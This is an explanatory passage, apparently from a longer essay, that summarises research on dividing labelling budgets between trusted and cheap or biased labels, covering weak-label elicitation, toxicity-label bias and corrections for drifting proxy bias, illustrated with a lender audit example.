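Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a fixed labelling budget between trusted and weak labels. A trusted label cost $1 in an imaginary currency, and a weak label from a small language model cost 10 cents. They trained Llama-3 8B, a larger model, on the weak labels and then on the trusted ones. The table shows their results, averaged over three language tasks, when each question came with two worked examples.

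| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 63% | All |
| $65 | 75% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 88% | None |

On a very small budget, weak labels were the better buy because they were correct often enough to improve the model. Once the model had learned what it could from them, trusted labels improved it more per dollar. With a budget of $257, weak labels made up 90% of the labels but only about half of the spending.

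The turning point comes earlier for more capable models, because they need fewer examples to bring out abilities they already have. GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge with ten trusted examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service allowed, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were useful. Both models are old, and today's would presumably need even fewer examples on tasks like these. The weak labels came from a model trained on correct answers, so they had no deliberate slant. Labels that are wrong more often than right on some kind of case, like the records in world two, would not be worth buying for those cases, even at 10 cents.

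*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) compared ways to combine 46,232 trusted labels with 878,620 biased ones to recognise toxic online comments. People supplied the trusted labels. The biased ones came from models trained to imitate people, which exaggerated some of the human biases about comments that mention particular groups.

Nanda and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. Training on the trusted labels alone and training on all 925,000 labels without distinguishing the trusted ones from the rest both scored between 94.2% and 94.3%. A model with separate outputs for the two kinds of label scored 94.7%. Training on everything and then continuing on only the trusted labels scored highest, at about 94.9% regardless of the method used in the first stage.

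This extra accuracy didn't make the models fairer by every measure. Nanda and colleagues compared harmless comments that mentioned an identity group with harmless comments that didn't. An unbiased model would rate the comments that mentioned a group as more toxic half the time, but all the models did so between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time. The model trained only on trusted labels was the least biased on this measure, but by a very small margin, most likely because the trusted labels were biased too, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. The results were also sensitive to the quality of the cheap labels. When their accuracy rose from 95% to 95.5%, the advantage of finishing on trusted labels fell from 0.6 points to 0.1.

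### Where trusted labels fall short

Trusted labels correct only the average gap across the applicants they cover. An audit of all the second lender's applicants would find an average gap of only 4.8 points, and correcting for it would not stop the model from rejecting group B. The lender has to measure the gap in group B separately, but a random sample of 100 applicants contains only about ten members of that group. If the auditor checks only group A, perhaps because its files are easier to verify, the audit will find no gap.

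The gap must also stay the same from the audit until the lender uses the records. If the staff start misrecording 80% of repayers after the audit, adding the old 48-point gap gives a repayment rate of 64% instead of the true 80%. If they misrecord every repayer, the corrected rate is 48% and the model rejects group B again. Staff who know which borrowers the auditor will check can undermine the correction even more by recording those borrowers honestly, so the lender should choose which borrowers to audit at random and keep the choice secret.

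Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, allow for a gap that changes. They measure how far corrected estimates missed the truth in past periods or experiments, subtract the average miss, and widen the confidence interval to reflect how much the misses varied. If an estimate has a standard error of 1 point and past misses had a standard deviation of 3, the 95% interval grows from about ±2 points to about ±6. This is sensible for a measurement that drifts, but it offers little protection against staff who are trying to game the measurement, because their next change needn't resemble the earlier ones. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues accept that no guarantee may be possible when the bias can vary arbitrarily.

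Errors in the trusted labels also carry over into the corrected estimate. If the auditor misses one repayment in ten, the estimate for group B will settle at 72%, however many borrowers the lender audits. An auditor can at least trace loan payments, but for the judgements about AI safety that worry Bowkis and colleagues, the experts who would supply the trusted labels may make the same mistakes as everybody else. The measured gap between the trusted and cheap labels would then be close to zero even if the cheap labels were wrong.
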